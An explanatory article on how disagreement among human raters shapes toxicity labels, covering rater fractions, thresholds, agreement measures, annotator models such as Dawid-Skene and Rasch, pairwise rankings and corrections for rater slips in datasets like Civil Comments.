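# Rater disagreement in toxicity labels: what the fraction of raters means and how it is used to train and threshold classifiers

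## How several people's ratings become a toxicity label

A toxicity classifier is a program that estimates whether people would find an online comment abusive. News sites and forums use these classifiers because comments arrive faster than moderators can read them, and social scientists use them to measure hostility across millions of posts. The classifiers learn from comments that people have rated. A company asks several paid raters the same question about each comment. The raters often disagree, so whoever builds the dataset has to decide which label to record.

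Dutta, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023), in *Modeling subjectivity (by Mimicking Annotator Annotation) in toxic comment identification across diverse communities*, discuss a reply that begins "Another great 'zinger'. You're an amusing fellow." One reader may take it as harassment, another as sarcasm that stops short of rudeness. Suppose seven of ten raters call it toxic. The dataset can keep either the rater fraction, 0.7, or the majority vote, "toxic", stored as 1. The majority vote would also be 1 if all ten raters had called the reply toxic, so anyone who receives only the vote can't tell that the raters disagreed.

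The usual definition of toxicity comes from Jigsaw, a unit of Google's parent company Alphabet that works on online abuse. *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification*, a 2019 paper by Jigsaw researchers Borkan, Dixon and colleagues, defines a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable in a way that would make someone want to leave the conversation. This definition partly describes the comment and partly predicts another person's reaction, but it doesn't specify who that person is.

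### Wikipedia personal attacks

Wulczyn, Thain and Dixon (2017), in *Ex Machina*, asked raters about something narrower, personal attacks on the "talk pages" attached to Wikipedia's articles and user accounts. The archive held 63 million comments from 2004 to 2015, too many for people to label, so the researchers selected 115,737. They drew 37,611 of these at random, but a majority of raters saw an attack in only 0.9% of them. To include more attacks, they added 78,126 comments by users whom Wikipedia had blocked for personal attacks, taking five comments from around each block. The share in this group was 16.9%. The overall share of 11.7% depends on how the two groups were combined, so it doesn't estimate how often Wikipedians attack each other.

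Wulczyn and colleagues recruited the 4,053 raters through Crowdflower, a crowd-work platform. Raters decided whether each comment contained a personal attack or harassment, and could mark it as aimed at the recipient, aimed at a third party, quoted from someone else, or of another kind. The researchers had tried several wordings of the question on 1,000 comments and kept the one that produced the most agreement. Raters first had to pass a ten-question test. After that, 10% of the questions they saw were test questions, placed at random, and anyone whose accuracy on them fell below 70% was removed, which excluded roughly the worst 2% of raters. At least ten people rated each comment, because the researchers found that ratings beyond ten improved the result very little.

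Choosing a question's wording for agreement makes raters' answers more alike, and so does screening raters with a test whose correct answers the researchers wrote. The disagreement left in the data is among people who passed the same test. Wulczyn and colleagues acknowledge that they know little about these people, and that the raters' idea of a personal attack may differ from that of the Wikipedia community.

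### Civil Comments

Civil Comments was a commenting plugin for independent news sites. When it shut down in 2017, its operators released the public comments in an open archive, and Jigsaw had raters label them. The comments date from 2015 to 2017 and come from about 50 English-language sites, according to the dataset catalogue of TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning library. The release contains 1,999,514 comments, split into 1,804,874 for training classifiers and two sets of 97,320 for evaluating them.

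In this data set, comments have fewer ratings, and the number varies more. VentureBeat's *Jigsaw releases data set to spur development of AI that detects toxic comments*, a report on the publication of the individual answers, gives almost 9,000 raters and 3 to 10 ratings per comment, though some comments received far more, in extreme cases thousands. Yue and Vance (2026), in *"You" Is Not Toxic*, analysed 1.25 million of the comments and found that 66% had exactly four raters. With four raters, the fraction can only be 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1, and one rater changing their answer moves it by 0.25. The raters also saw each comment on its own, so someone judging a sarcastic reply could not see what it was responding to.

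### From four answers to one fraction

Civil Comments raters chose among "Very Toxic", "Toxic", "Hard to Say" and "Not Toxic". *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?* (Goyal, Kivlichan and colleagues, 2022) prints the definitions from a later rating form with nearly the same options. On that form, a toxic comment is "somewhat likely" to make a user leave the discussion or give up on sharing their perspective, and a very toxic one is "very likely" to. A non-toxic comment is neutral, civil or even nice. The middle option, "I'm not sure", is for comments that a reader could take as toxic depending on the context.

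Papers With Code 2's *Civil Comments*, a catalogue page that reproduces part of Jigsaw's own description of the data, gives the rule for turning answers into numbers: each value is the fraction of raters who believed the attribute applied to the comment. This covers the two toxic answers well enough. It is less explicit about "Hard to Say", since an undecided rater has neither affirmed nor denied that the comment is toxic. Dutta and colleagues, most of whom worked at Google, supply the missing step. "Toxic" and "Very Toxic" count as 1, while "Not Toxic" and unsure count as 0. Yue and Vance read the column in the same way:

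rater fraction = (Very Toxic + Toxic) ÷ (Very Toxic + Toxic + Hard to Say + Not Toxic)

An undecided rater therefore counts in the denominator but not the numerator, so "Hard to Say" has the same effect on the fraction as "Not Toxic". If four of ten raters choose a toxic answer, three choose "Hard to Say" and three choose "Not Toxic", the fraction is 0.4. It would be 4 of 7, or 0.57, if Jigsaw had left out the undecided raters, and 0.55 if it had counted each of them as half a vote. If the raters understood the middle option as the later form defines it, some of those three meant that the answer depended on a conversation they could not see, but their answers were coded the same way as "Not Toxic".

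The fraction also reflects only how many raters objected, not how strongly. A comment that all ten raters find mildly rude gets 1.0, and so does one that all ten find vicious.

The 0.5 threshold comes from a public competition that Jigsaw ran on Kaggle in 2019 using the data. The data card for Hugging Face's *Jigsaw Unintended Bias in Toxicity Classification* gives the competition's target as the toxicity column made binary at 0.5 or above. The definition of toxicity doesn't single out that number, but researchers, including Yue and Vance, have used it in later work and usually describe the result as a majority vote. Strictly, it isn't one, because a comment that two of four raters call toxic has a fraction of exactly 0.5 and counts as toxic without a majority. Such ties are not unusual in this dataset, where most comments have four raters.

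Other teams have used different scales and rules. A separate Wikipedia dataset, with about 160,000 comments and roughly ten raters per comment, used a five-step scale: very toxic, toxic, neither, healthy and very healthy. According to TensorFlow, the version that Jigsaw prepared for an earlier Kaggle contest labels a comment 1 if a majority of raters judged it toxic. *Towards non-toxic landscapes* (2019), a classifier study that used the same ratings, labeled a comment toxic if it had more than two toxic answers and more toxic answers than healthy ones. A comment with three toxic answers, two healthy ones and five of "neither" has a rater fraction of 0.3, and it is toxic under the second rule but not the first.

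### Measuring agreement

A plain percentage of agreement is misleading when most comments are harmless. Imagine raters who never read the comments and simply tick "attack" at random one time in ten. Two of them would still give the same answer on 82% of comments (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1), nearly always because both ticked "no attack". Krippendorff's alpha is a measure of agreement that takes out this free agreement. It sets the disagreement observed between pairs of raters, D_o, against the disagreement D_e that chance would produce from the same overall mix of answers:

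alpha = 1 − D_o ÷ D_e

Alpha is 1 when raters never disagree, 0 when they disagree as often as chance predicts, and negative when they disagree more often than that. Wulczyn and colleagues chose it because it can handle raters who each see a different batch of comments.

Their corpus has an alpha of 0.45, which means its raters disagreed 55% as often as they would by chance. The actual rate of disagreement depends on how often raters answer "attack". If one answer in ten is "attack", chance would produce disagreement in 18% of pairs, so an alpha of 0.45 means disagreement in about 10%. If half the answers were "attack", the same alpha would mean disagreement in more than a quarter of pairs. Dutta and colleagues use a conventional verbal scale, which the statisticians Landis and Koch drew up for a related measure, that labels anything from 0.41 to 0.60 "moderate".

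For Civil Comments, Dutta and colleagues report an alpha of only 0.136, or "slight" agreement, from five ratings on each of 25,500 comments. This can't be compared directly with the alpha for personal attacks on Wikipedia, which is about three times as high, because the raters answered different questions about different kinds of comments. Two thirds of the 25,500 comments were selected because they concerned Black or LGBTQ people, while the Wikipedia corpus overrepresents users whom administrators had already blocked, some of them presumably for obvious attacks. Alpha depends on the comments as much as on the raters. It also treats every mismatch alike, so a careless click counts as much as a considered difference of opinion.

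### Labels, scores and thresholds

A classifier turns the text of a comment into a score between 0 and 1. Wulczyn and colleagues used simple models that worked from short runs of letters or words. Training adjusts a model's internal weights until its scores for the example comments are close to the targets that people supplied. A hard label is a target of exactly 0 or 1, such as the majority vote. A soft label is a target that can lie in between, here the rater fraction.

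"Close" usually means low cross-entropy. For a target y and a score s, the penalty is

−[y log s + (1 − y) log(1 − s)]

Seven of ten raters called the earlier comment toxic. With the hard label, y is 1 and the penalty keeps falling as the score rises towards 1, so training keeps pushing the model towards certainty. With the soft label, y is 0.7 and the penalty is smallest at a score of 0.7, where it is 0.61 (using natural logarithms). A score of 0.99 would give a penalty of 1.39. The three dissenting ratings therefore affect training under the soft label, although they had no influence under the hard label.

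The meaning of a classifier's score therefore depends on the labels used to train it. Wulczyn and colleagues, who found that training on fractions produced better classifiers, explain that a model trained on fractions predicts what share of raters would call a comment an attack, while one trained on majority votes predicts how likely it is that most of them would. The two scores can differ even if both models are perfect. Suppose 70% of all possible raters would call a comment an attack. The first model should give it 0.7. But ten raters chosen at random will produce six or more "attack" votes about 85% of the time, so the second model should give it about 0.85. VentureBeat uses the first interpretation for Civil Comments, treating seven toxic ratings out of ten as a 70% likelihood that someone will find the comment toxic.

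The model gives each comment a score, and someone has to choose the threshold above which a comment is treated as toxic. A strict site and a lenient one can therefore use the same model with different thresholds. Jigsaw's Perspective API, a public scoring service that closes at the end of 2026, works this way.

Because the threshold is a separate choice, researchers often evaluate classifiers with AUC ("area under the curve"), which doesn't depend on one. AUC is the chance that a random toxic comment gets a higher score than a random non-toxic one. Suppose a model gives two toxic comments 0.9 and 0.4 and two non-toxic comments 0.5 and 0.1. It orders three of the four possible pairs correctly, so its AUC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5, and Borkan and colleagues point out that at 1.0 some threshold separates the two groups perfectly. AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so halving every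 score leaves it unchanged but ruins the model's calibration, the match between its scores and observed frequencies. AUC also requires every test comment to be labeled either toxic or non-toxic, so a model trained on fractions is usually still tested against majority-vote labels.

Several kinds of evidence help in judging how informative a fraction like 0.7 is. Theory can establish what the fraction estimates under stated assumptions, and repeated ratings by the same person can separate mistakes from settled opinions. Experiments and hand-sorted cases examine which features of a comment make raters disagree, while surveys show how ratings vary with who the raters are. Training experiments compare fractions with votes as targets, and audits of deployed systems test the scores and thresholds that sites use.

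## What a fraction of raters measures, in theory

If every person in a company's pool of raters judged the same comment, some share of them, p, would call it toxic. Yue and Vance call p the comment's "propensity". Nobody observes p directly, because a dataset holds only the answers of the four or ten people who happened to receive the comment. The fraction of those people who call it toxic estimates p, much as a poll estimates an election result.

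The value of p is defined for a particular pool of raters. A reply could have a p of 0.7 among crowd workers and 0.4 among regulars of the forum where it appeared. Hiring more crowd workers would then only improve the estimate of the 0.7.

### Sampling error

If n raters come from the pool at random, the typical distance between their fraction and p is the standard error:

standard error = √(p(1 − p) ÷ n)

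If 40% of all potential raters would call a comment toxic (p = 0.4), the standard error of the observed fraction is about 0.24 with four raters and 0.15 with ten. Quadrupling the number of raters halves the error, so reducing it to 0.05 would take 96 raters. With four raters, all four will call the comment non-toxic about 13% of the time, and three or more will call it toxic about 18% of the time.

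The error matters more once the fraction is thresholded at 0.5. Most of the pool would not call this comment toxic, yet an "at least half" rule labels it toxic about 52% of the time with four raters and 37% with ten. The four-rater figure is higher largely because the rule counts 2–2 ties as toxic, and these occur 35% of the time. Requiring three of four raters would lower the rate to 18%, but it would also miss more than half of the comments with a p of 0.6, which most of the pool would call toxic.

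These mistakes don't cancel out over a whole dataset. Far more comments have a p below 0.5 than above it, so chance moves more comments above the threshold than below it. In the part of Civil Comments that Yue and Vance analysed, the "at least half" rule flags 7.6% of comments. They estimate that a majority of infinitely many raters would flag 6.5%, based on the distribution of p across comments that best fits the recorded votes. The estimate is rough, because a related model of theirs fits some of the votes badly. Among comments with five or six raters, it predicts that 21% have exactly one toxic vote, but the true share is 70%.

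Noisy labels also weaken the patterns researchers look for in them. Yue and Vance measured how much more likely a reply is to be toxic when the comment above it is toxic. The ratio was 1.63 when each label came from a single rater and 2.39 when it came from all the raters. They estimate that it would be 2.82 with infinitely many raters.

The formula for the standard error assumes that n was fixed in advance. Yue and Vance infer from the data that Civil Comments instead used four raters for most comments and added more where those four disagreed. This puts the extra ratings where they are most useful, but it biases the fraction slightly towards whichever of 0 or 1 is nearer. Suppose a company stops after four identical answers and otherwise collects ten. A comment with a p of 0.4 would then get an average fraction of 0.38, because four "not toxic" answers sometimes end the rating before anyone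 can call the comment toxic.

The same people rate many comments, and a lenient rater lowers the fraction for each one, so the error averages out across comments more slowly than independent errors would. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) examined how this affects statistical tests. For a toxicity dataset, the best number of raters per item rose from 9 to 20 when the calculation accounted for separate groups of raters working on separate batches. For DICES, a set of chatbot conversations with unusually many raters, it rose from 40 to 100 when the calculation tracked individual raters across items.

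### How well a few raters predict ten others

To measure the value of extra raters directly, Wulczyn and colleagues collected 20 ratings of each of 8,000 Wikipedia comments, half from their random sample and half from the comments by blocked users. They then split each comment's raters at random. Ten raters supplied the answer to be predicted, and the fraction among one to ten of the others was the prediction.

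The researchers scored the predictions in two ways. AUC measures how well the small group's fraction separates the comments that most of the ten raters called attacks from the rest. Spearman correlation measures how closely the ranking of comments by the small group's fraction matches the ranking by the ten raters' fraction. The table reports averages over 25 random splits, and both measures have a maximum of 100.

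| Raters making the prediction | AUC | Spearman correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88.5 | 53.6 |
| 3 | 95.5 | 64.8 |
| 5 | 97.1 | 68.3 |
| 10 | 98.5 | 71.1 |

Going from one rater to three adds seven points of AUC, while going from five to ten adds only 1.4. These diminishing returns are consistent with the standard error being inversely proportional to the square root of the number of raters.

The AUC figures are higher than they would be on contested comments alone. Fewer than 1% of the random sample were attacks, so most of the pairs used to compute the AUC compare a fairly clear attack with an obviously harmless comment. Pairs that are much harder to order, such as a comment with a p of 0.6 and one with a p of 0.4, are rare. The Spearman correlation between the rankings from two groups of ten raters is only 71, partly because each group has its own sampling error and partly because so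 many comments sit at or near 0, where one stray answer changes the order. Ten raters are enough to find the attacks that most people recognize, but they still leave a standard error of 0.15 on a comment that splits opinion.

### Share, majority and severity

People read a score of 0.7 in at least three ways. It could mean that 70% of people would object to the comment, that there is a 70% chance that a majority would object, or that the comment is 70% of the way up a scale of toxicity.

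The majority probability can be calculated from the share. This table shows how often a comment would be labeled "toxic" under three rules, for different values of p.

| Share who would say "toxic" (p) | At least 2 of 4 raters | At least 5 of 10 | At least 6 of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5% | under 1% | under 1% |
| 0.3 | 35% | 15% | 5% |
| 0.4 | 52% | 37% | 17% |
| 0.5 | 69% | 62% | 38% |
| 0.7 | 92% | 95% | 85% |
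| 0.9 | over 99% | over 99% | over 99% |

The 85% for a p of 0.7 is the score of 0.85 from the earlier example of training on majority votes. If those votes had come from four raters, with ties counted as toxic, the ideal score would be 0.92. The meaning of a vote-trained score therefore depends on how many raters each comment had and how the dataset's builders handled ties, and users can't tell either from the score alone. As the number of raters grows, the majority probability approaches 0 or 1 for every comment whose p isn't exactly 0.5, while the share stays the same.

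In every column the percentage rises with p. Two ideal models would therefore rank comments in the same order and have the same AUC, but the same threshold would select different comments. A threshold of 0.8 on the share selects comments that at least four fifths of people find toxic, while a threshold of 0.8 on the chance of a strict majority of ten raters also selects comments that only about two thirds find toxic.

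The fraction of raters doesn't measure severity, because it counts objections without regard to their strength. A coded threat that most raters don't understand can have a low p and still be far worse than a mild insult that everybody recognizes. Jigsaw's documentation for the Perspective API describes the score as a share of people, so that 0.8 for "You are an idiot" indicates that "8 out of 10 people would perceive that comment as toxic". A GitHub user who quotes this passage asks whether the scores from Unitary's toxicity models are probabilities of the same kind or show the extent of the toxicity. The question is reasonable, since either could be expressed as a number between 0 and 1. Perspective has a separate "Severe Toxicity" score, which Perspective API's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* lists alongside the scores for insults and threats.

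### One true label and fallible raters

The meaning of p also depends on why raters disagree. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, started from medical records in which several doctors take a history from the same patient and write down different things. Dawid and Skene assumed that each patient has one true answer, which nobody knows, and that each doctor makes mistakes at their own rate.

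Carried over to comments, the assumption is that each one is either truly toxic or truly not. Every rater then has two characteristic numbers: how often they say "toxic" to a truly toxic comment, and how often they say it to a harmless one. Given those numbers, Bayes's rule turns a set of answers into a probability:

chance that the comment is truly toxic ∝ (share of all comments that are truly toxic) × (chance of each rater's answer if the comment is toxic, multiplied together)

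The same product for "not toxic" completes the calculation, and dividing by the sum of the two makes the probabilities add up to 1.

Passonneau and Carpenter (2014), in *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation*, work through a case with three raters. Their own data concerned the meanings of words, but the numbers suit any question with two answers. Suppose 20% of comments are truly toxic. Anna says "toxic" to 75% of toxic comments and to 40% of harmless ones, so she flags a lot. Ben's figures are 65% and 30%. Carla is the most accurate, with 90% and 20%. Anna and Ben call a comment toxic and Carla doesn't:

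- truly toxic: 0.2 × 0.75 × 0.65 × 0.1 = 0.00975
- truly not toxic: 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.0768

The comment has a rater fraction of 0.67 and a majority for "toxic", yet the probability that it is truly toxic is only 0.11.

In practice, nobody knows the raters' error rates beforehand. Dawid and Skene's method estimates them with the EM algorithm. It starts from provisional labels, such as the majority votes, and estimates how often each rater departs from them. It then uses those error rates to revise the labels, and repeats both steps until the estimates settle. A rater who predictably flags too much still contributes information, but one who clicks at random ends up with no influence on the labels.

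On this view, a fraction of 0.7 is evidence of whether the comment is truly toxic and reveals little about public opinion. Suppose ten equally good raters each catch 80% of toxic comments and wrongly flag 10% of harmless ones, and a tenth of all comments are toxic. If seven of the ten say "toxic", the probability that the comment is truly toxic is over 99.9%, so the other three almost certainly made a mistake.

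That conclusion rests on two assumptions, both doubtful for toxicity labels. The first is that raters err independently. Passonneau and Carpenter mention a project on finding names in text where annotators tended to miss the same difficult names, and sarcasm could easily mislead several raters in the same way. When raters share errors, multiplying their answers together gives far too much certainty. The second assumption is that a true label exists. There are facts about a patient's history, but whether a remark would make "someone" leave a conversation depends on who that person is. The model treats a rater with a settled minority view like one with a high error rate, so that rater's opinion counts less the better the algorithm works.

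### Raters with different tolerances

The Rasch model, which takes its name from the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch, has no need for a true label. Rasch developed it for school tests, where a pupil's chance of answering correctly depends on their ability minus the difficulty of the question. For toxicity, the chance of a "toxic" answer depends on the comment's severity, θ, minus the rater's tolerance, α:

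log(chance of "toxic" ÷ chance of "not toxic") = θ − α

A rater whose tolerance equals the comment's severity says "toxic" half the time. The chance rises to 73% if their tolerance is one unit lower and falls to 27% if it is one unit higher. The share p is the average of these chances over the whole pool. People with different standards can be expected to disagree.

Kennedy, Bacon and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring a hate speech spectrum with faceted Rasch item response theory*, built a large dataset around this idea, the Measuring Hate Speech corpus. It contains 50,070 comments from YouTube, Twitter and Reddit, and 11,143 crowd workers in the United States rated them. Instead of one question, raters answered ten, from whether a comment was respectful to whether it called for genocide, mostly on five-step scales. The model compares each step k on a scale with the step below it:

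log(chance of answer k ÷ chance of answer k − 1) = θ − δ − α − τ

Here δ is the difficulty of the question, and τ is the extra difficulty of reaching step k. Questions differ in difficulty because, for example, fewer comments call for genocide than are disrespectful. Kennedy and colleagues call α the rater's "severity", but "tolerance" is easier to follow because a higher α makes answers that indicate hate less likely.

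A rater who rates many comments as hateful could be strict or could have received an especially hateful batch. To tell these apart, the researchers gave each rater six comments from a shared reference set and 20 others, with both groups spread across the range from supportive to genocidal. Each of the other comments went to four raters, and the overlaps linked all the raters into one network. The resulting scores had an estimated reliability of 94% for both comments and raters.

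Kennedy and colleagues conclude that two raters with very different tolerances should give different answers about the same comment, and that what matters is whether each applies their own standard consistently. A low Krippendorff's alpha, which usually raises concern, is therefore poor evidence by itself that the ratings are bad.

Once human raters have fixed the scale, researchers can place other raters on it. Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, had nine large language models rate 70 of the reference comments, each of which had more than 200 human ratings. All nine models were less tolerant than the median human. A fraction computed from the models' ratings would therefore estimate p for a different, stricter population.

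*Hate Speech Classifiers Learn Human-Like Social Stereotypes* (2021) also fits Rasch models to hate speech labels without assuming a ground truth, and suggests reading a comment's difficulty as its "controversiality". That reading doesn't quite follow from the equation, because nearly all raters judge a comment with an extreme difficulty alike. Raters disagree most when a comment's severity is close to the typical rater's tolerance.

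The model is limited because it places every comment and every rater on a single scale. Raters may have different thresholds, but under the model they must all agree, apart from noise, about which comments are worse. It can't represent a disagreement in which one group objects to swearing and another objects to contempt for immigrants. Kennedy and colleagues also used measures of fit to the model when they removed low-quality raters, and a rater with a coherent but unusual ordering of comments could fail such a check.

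A compromise is to assume that raters make errors but let each group have its own true answers. *NUTMEG* (2025) does this, and in simulated data, the smaller the minority, the more ratings the method needed to recover its view. This is partly because small groups rate few of the comments. If a group makes up 10% of the pool and each comment goes to four random raters, about 66% of the comments get no rating from that group.

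### Two ways to reach 0.5

Two different pools of raters could judge a comment with a severity of 1. In the first pool, everyone has a tolerance of 1 and is undecided, calling the comment toxic 50% of the time. In the second, half the people have a tolerance of −3 and call it toxic 98% of the time, while the other half have a tolerance of 5 and do so 2% of the time. Both pools have a p of exactly 0.5.

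The fraction of raters who say "toxic" can't distinguish a pool of undecided people from one split evenly into two firm camps. A random person from either pool says "toxic" with a probability of one half, so the number of toxic answers follows the same distribution however many raters a company hires. Asking the same people again would separate the two cases, because members of a firm camp would repeat their answers. The difference matters to a moderator because few undecided people will mind either decision much, whereas with two camps any decision will look plainly wrong to half the readers.

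Graded answers can also help distinguish undecided raters, who gather in the middle of a scale from "fine" to "vicious", from opposed camps, which form two peaks. *Are we chasing ghosts?* (2026) measures polarization from the shape of such distributions and tests how many raters this takes. The estimates became steadier with more raters, but the improvement was marginal beyond about 20 per item, a number few toxicity datasets reach. Some variation remained however many raters there were.

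Civil Comments offered raters a middle option, "Hard to Say", but counts it the same as "Not Toxic". If all four of a comment's raters choose it, the fraction is 0, not 0.5. A fraction of 0.5 means that half the raters picked one of the toxic answers, though some of them may have been unsure.

### Ranking pairs instead of counting votes

Jigsaw moved away from yes-or-no questions in its fourth Kaggle competition, announced in SJSU's *Kaggle Competition Jigsaw Rate Severity of Toxic Comments*. In its description of the contest, Jigsaw acknowledges that each individual may have "their own bar for toxicity" and that researchers have rightly objected that majority votes discard meaningful information. Jigsaw says it is much easier to judge which of two comments is more toxic, and that raters agree far more often when one is clearly worse.

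The Rasch equation gives a reason to expect this. Suppose a rater with tolerance α sees two comments, with severities θ₁ and θ₂, and finds exactly one of them toxic. The odds that it is comment 1 are

e^(θ₁ − α) ÷ e^(θ₂ − α) = e^(θ₁ − θ₂)

When a rater compares two comments, the rater's tolerance cancels out. Strict and lenient raters should therefore be equally likely to pick a given comment as the more toxic one, even though they would judge each comment very differently on its own. Comparisons can also separate two comments that every rater calls toxic. The fraction is the same for both, but raters can still say which is worse.

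The competition used about 14,000 comments from Wikipedia talk pages. Raters whom Jigsaw describes as experts compared the comments in pairs, each using their own idea of toxicity. Competitors had to score every comment, and Jigsaw measured how often the scores ordered a pair the same way a rater had, over several hundred thousand comparisons. *Which one is more toxic?* (Das, Saha and Das, 2022), a paper by competitors, reports that the winning entry agreed with the raters 81.39% of the time. Guessing would give 50%. No entry could reach 100%, because raters sometimes ordered the same pair differently, and Jigsaw expected people to choose more or less at random when neither comment was toxic.

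Das and colleagues reviewed the 100 pairs on which their best single model contradicted the human answer most strongly. They blamed the rater in 68 cases and the model in 3, and found the two comments equally toxic in the remaining 29. The sample is small and covers only extreme cases, and the model's own developers did the judging. Blaming the rater also assumes that the pair has a correct order, just as a true label is assumed for single comments. Still, the 29 ties show that forcing raters to choose can produce a preference where there is none, and some of the 68 were presumably careless errors.

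Rankings also don't show how severe a comment must be before people call it toxic, which the fraction of raters does reflect. The pairs alone can't supply this information because adding 5 to every comment's severity would not change any predicted comparison.

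## Repeated ratings: separating slips from settled disagreement

When half the raters call a comment toxic, asking the same people again can show whether they are undecided or firmly split. If each answer is effectively a coin toss, about half of the raters will change their answer. If they form two firm camps and each person gives their usual answer 98% of the time, only about 4% will change (2 × 0.98 × 0.02).

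The comparison also works for less extreme comments. If people judge the comment afresh each time, the rate at which two different raters disagree minus the rate at which raters disagree with their own earlier answers equals twice the variance of the raters' personal chances of saying "toxic". This difference is zero for the undecided pool and 46 percentage points for the two camps.

A rater's consistency is informative even when raters aren't expected to agree with each other. *An Information Retrieval Approach to Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* (2021) gives the example of favorite ice cream flavors, which differ between people, although each person should name the same one when asked twice. The paper recommends checking hate speech raters for this kind of consistency and mentions no earlier study that had done so.

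### Primary labels and slips

In *The Disagreement Deconvolution*, Gordon, Zhou and colleagues (2021) used repeated ratings to correct toxicity data. They define a rater's primary label as the answer the rater would give most often if asked about the same comment many times, while paying attention and not remembering earlier answers. Any other answer is a slip, whether from a misclick, a misreading or a temporary change of mind. For a yes-or-no question, the chance of a slip, f, can't exceed 0.5 because the primary label is by definition the more frequent answer.

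A single rating doesn't reveal whether it is a slip, but a changed answer shows that one of two ratings must be. A rater gives the same answer twice if both ratings match the primary label, which has a probability of (1 − f)², or if both are slips, which has a probability of f². The self-disagreement rate r covers the remaining cases:

r = 1 − (1 − f)² − f² = 2f − 2f²

Solving for f gives

f = (1 − √(1 − 2r)) ÷ 2

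If raters change their answer 21.4% of the time when they rate the same item twice, then f, the chance that a single rating is a slip, is 0.122. The rate of changed answers is nearly twice f because either of the two ratings could be the slip.

### Correcting the fraction

Let p* be the share of raters whose primary label is "toxic". The observed fraction p contains the people in this group who didn't slip, plus the people outside it who did:

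p = p*(1 − f) + (1 − p*)f

Rearranging gives the corrected share:

p* = (p − f) ÷ (1 − 2f)

If 30% of a comment's ratings are "toxic" and f is 0.122, the corrected share is 0.178 ÷ 0.756, or about 0.24. The 24% of raters who really consider the comment toxic contribute about 21 of the 30 percentage points, and slips by the other 76% contribute about 9.

The correction moves every fraction away from 0.5, which Gordon and colleagues call "sharpening". It also magnifies sampling error, here by about a third, because it divides by 0.756. When p is smaller than f, the formula gives a negative share, which the method clips to 0. It also clips results above 1 to 1. With an f of 0.122, a comment that one rater in ten calls toxic gets a corrected share of 0. The method therefore treats the toxic label as a slip, even if that rater would give the same answer every time.

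### Estimating the slip rate

Ideally, each rater would judge each comment several times. The Civil Comments data, which Gordon and colleagues call the Jigsaw dataset, contains 100,696 repeated ratings, but hardly any comments have more than two of them. That is too few to estimate f for each comment separately.

Gordon and colleagues therefore pooled comments with similar fractions into 20 strata, each 0.05 wide, because they assumed that people slip more often on contested comments than on obvious ones. In the stratum from just above 0.55 through 0.6, raters changed their answer 29.1% of the time, which gives an f of about 0.18, so a comment that six of ten raters called toxic has a corrected share of about 0.65. Across the dataset, the mean f is 0.122, meaning that roughly one rating in eight differs from the rater's primary label.

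Many datasets contain no repeated ratings. For these, the researchers used matrix factorization, a technique from recommender systems. It arranges the ratings in a table of comments and raters, finds groups of raters who answer similarly, and uses those patterns to predict each rater's answers. If it predicted every primary label correctly, its only errors would be slips, and its error rate would equal f.

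On the Jigsaw data this method gives 0.163 instead of 0.122. One reason to expect an overestimate is that a settled but unusual opinion looks like a slip if no similar rater shares it. A second bias lowers the estimate, because 0.163 is the error rate on the ratings used to fit the model. The error rate on held-out ratings was 0.222. Gordon and colleagues chose the lower figure because it was closer to the estimates from repeated ratings. The two biases partly cancel out here, but they may not in a dataset without repeated ratings, where nobody can check.

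The researchers tested the whole procedure on 577 comments that some people had rated at least three times. They took each person's most frequent answer to a comment as the primary label, which gave 2,662 labels to compare with the method's estimates. The observed slip rate was 0.101, compared with estimates of 0.112 from strata and 0.136 from factorization. Starting from one random answer per person, the correction closed 35.5% of the gap in AUC between the raw ratings and the primary labels, and 27.4% of the gap in accuracy.

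### How well the majority answer matches individual raters

A standard test compares a classifier's output with the majority label for each comment. Gordon and colleagues instead drew ten labels per comment from the corrected distribution and compared the output with each one. A classifier that calls a comment toxic is then correct for the raters whose primary label is "toxic" and incorrect for the others.

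They applied this test to an "oracle", an imaginary classifier that always gives the majority answer. The oracle would score a perfect 1.0 on a standard test, but its AUC on the Jigsaw data is 0.73 when measured against individual primary labels. This result depends on how f is estimated. Using factorization raises it to 0.81, and leaving the ratings uncorrected lowers it to 0.70.

The paper's summary compares the oracle's AUC of 0.73 with the 0.95 that the best published models had achieved on standard tests, so the two figures describe different classifiers. Gordon and colleagues also tested one real model, an LSTM (a type of neural network that reads text in sequence) with a design popular among the Kaggle competitors. Its AUC fell from 0.973 on the standard test to 0.726 on theirs.

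Most of the oracle's loss comes from toxic labels it misses. Its recall, the share of toxic labels it catches, is only 0.494, so about half of all "toxic" primary labels belong to comments that most raters consider acceptable. Its precision, the share of labels on flagged comments that are toxic, is 0.774.

For four other tasks, the researchers report the oracle's accuracy, which is the share of individual labels that match the majority answer. Two are social tasks (judging the credibility of articles and rating adult content on web pages), and two are classic machine-learning tasks (identifying which meaning a word has in a sentence and recognizing objects in small photographs).

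| Task | Method for estimating f | Mean f | Accuracy on raw ratings | Accuracy on primary labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Article credibility | Factorization | 0.302 | 49.1% | 62.6% |
| Adult content | Strata | 0.054 | 79.1% | 79.5% |
| Adult content | Factorization | 0.226 | 79.1% | 83.5% |
| Word meanings | Factorization | 0.100 | 98.7% | 99.7% |
| Photographs | Factorization | 0.114 | 90.1% | 91.1% |

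The majority answer represents individuals much better on the classic tasks than on the social ones, as Gordon and colleagues expected. For adult content, factorization gives a value of f four times the one obtained from repeated ratings, which is a reason to be cautious about factorization. The credibility figure is based only on factorization and on just 50 articles, so the improvement from 49.1% to 62.6% is uncertain.

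### Whether 0.73 is a ceiling

Gordon and colleagues describe the oracle's results as the highest scores that any classifier could achieve. Stanford HAI's article about the study, *Why AI Struggles To Recognize Toxic Speech on Social Media* (2021), likewise says that the real score is "at most .73". This is correct for accuracy, because no single answer can match more raters than the majority answer. It is wrong for AUC, which measures how well a classifier ranks comments. The oracle outputs only 0 or 1, so it can't rank the comments within either group.

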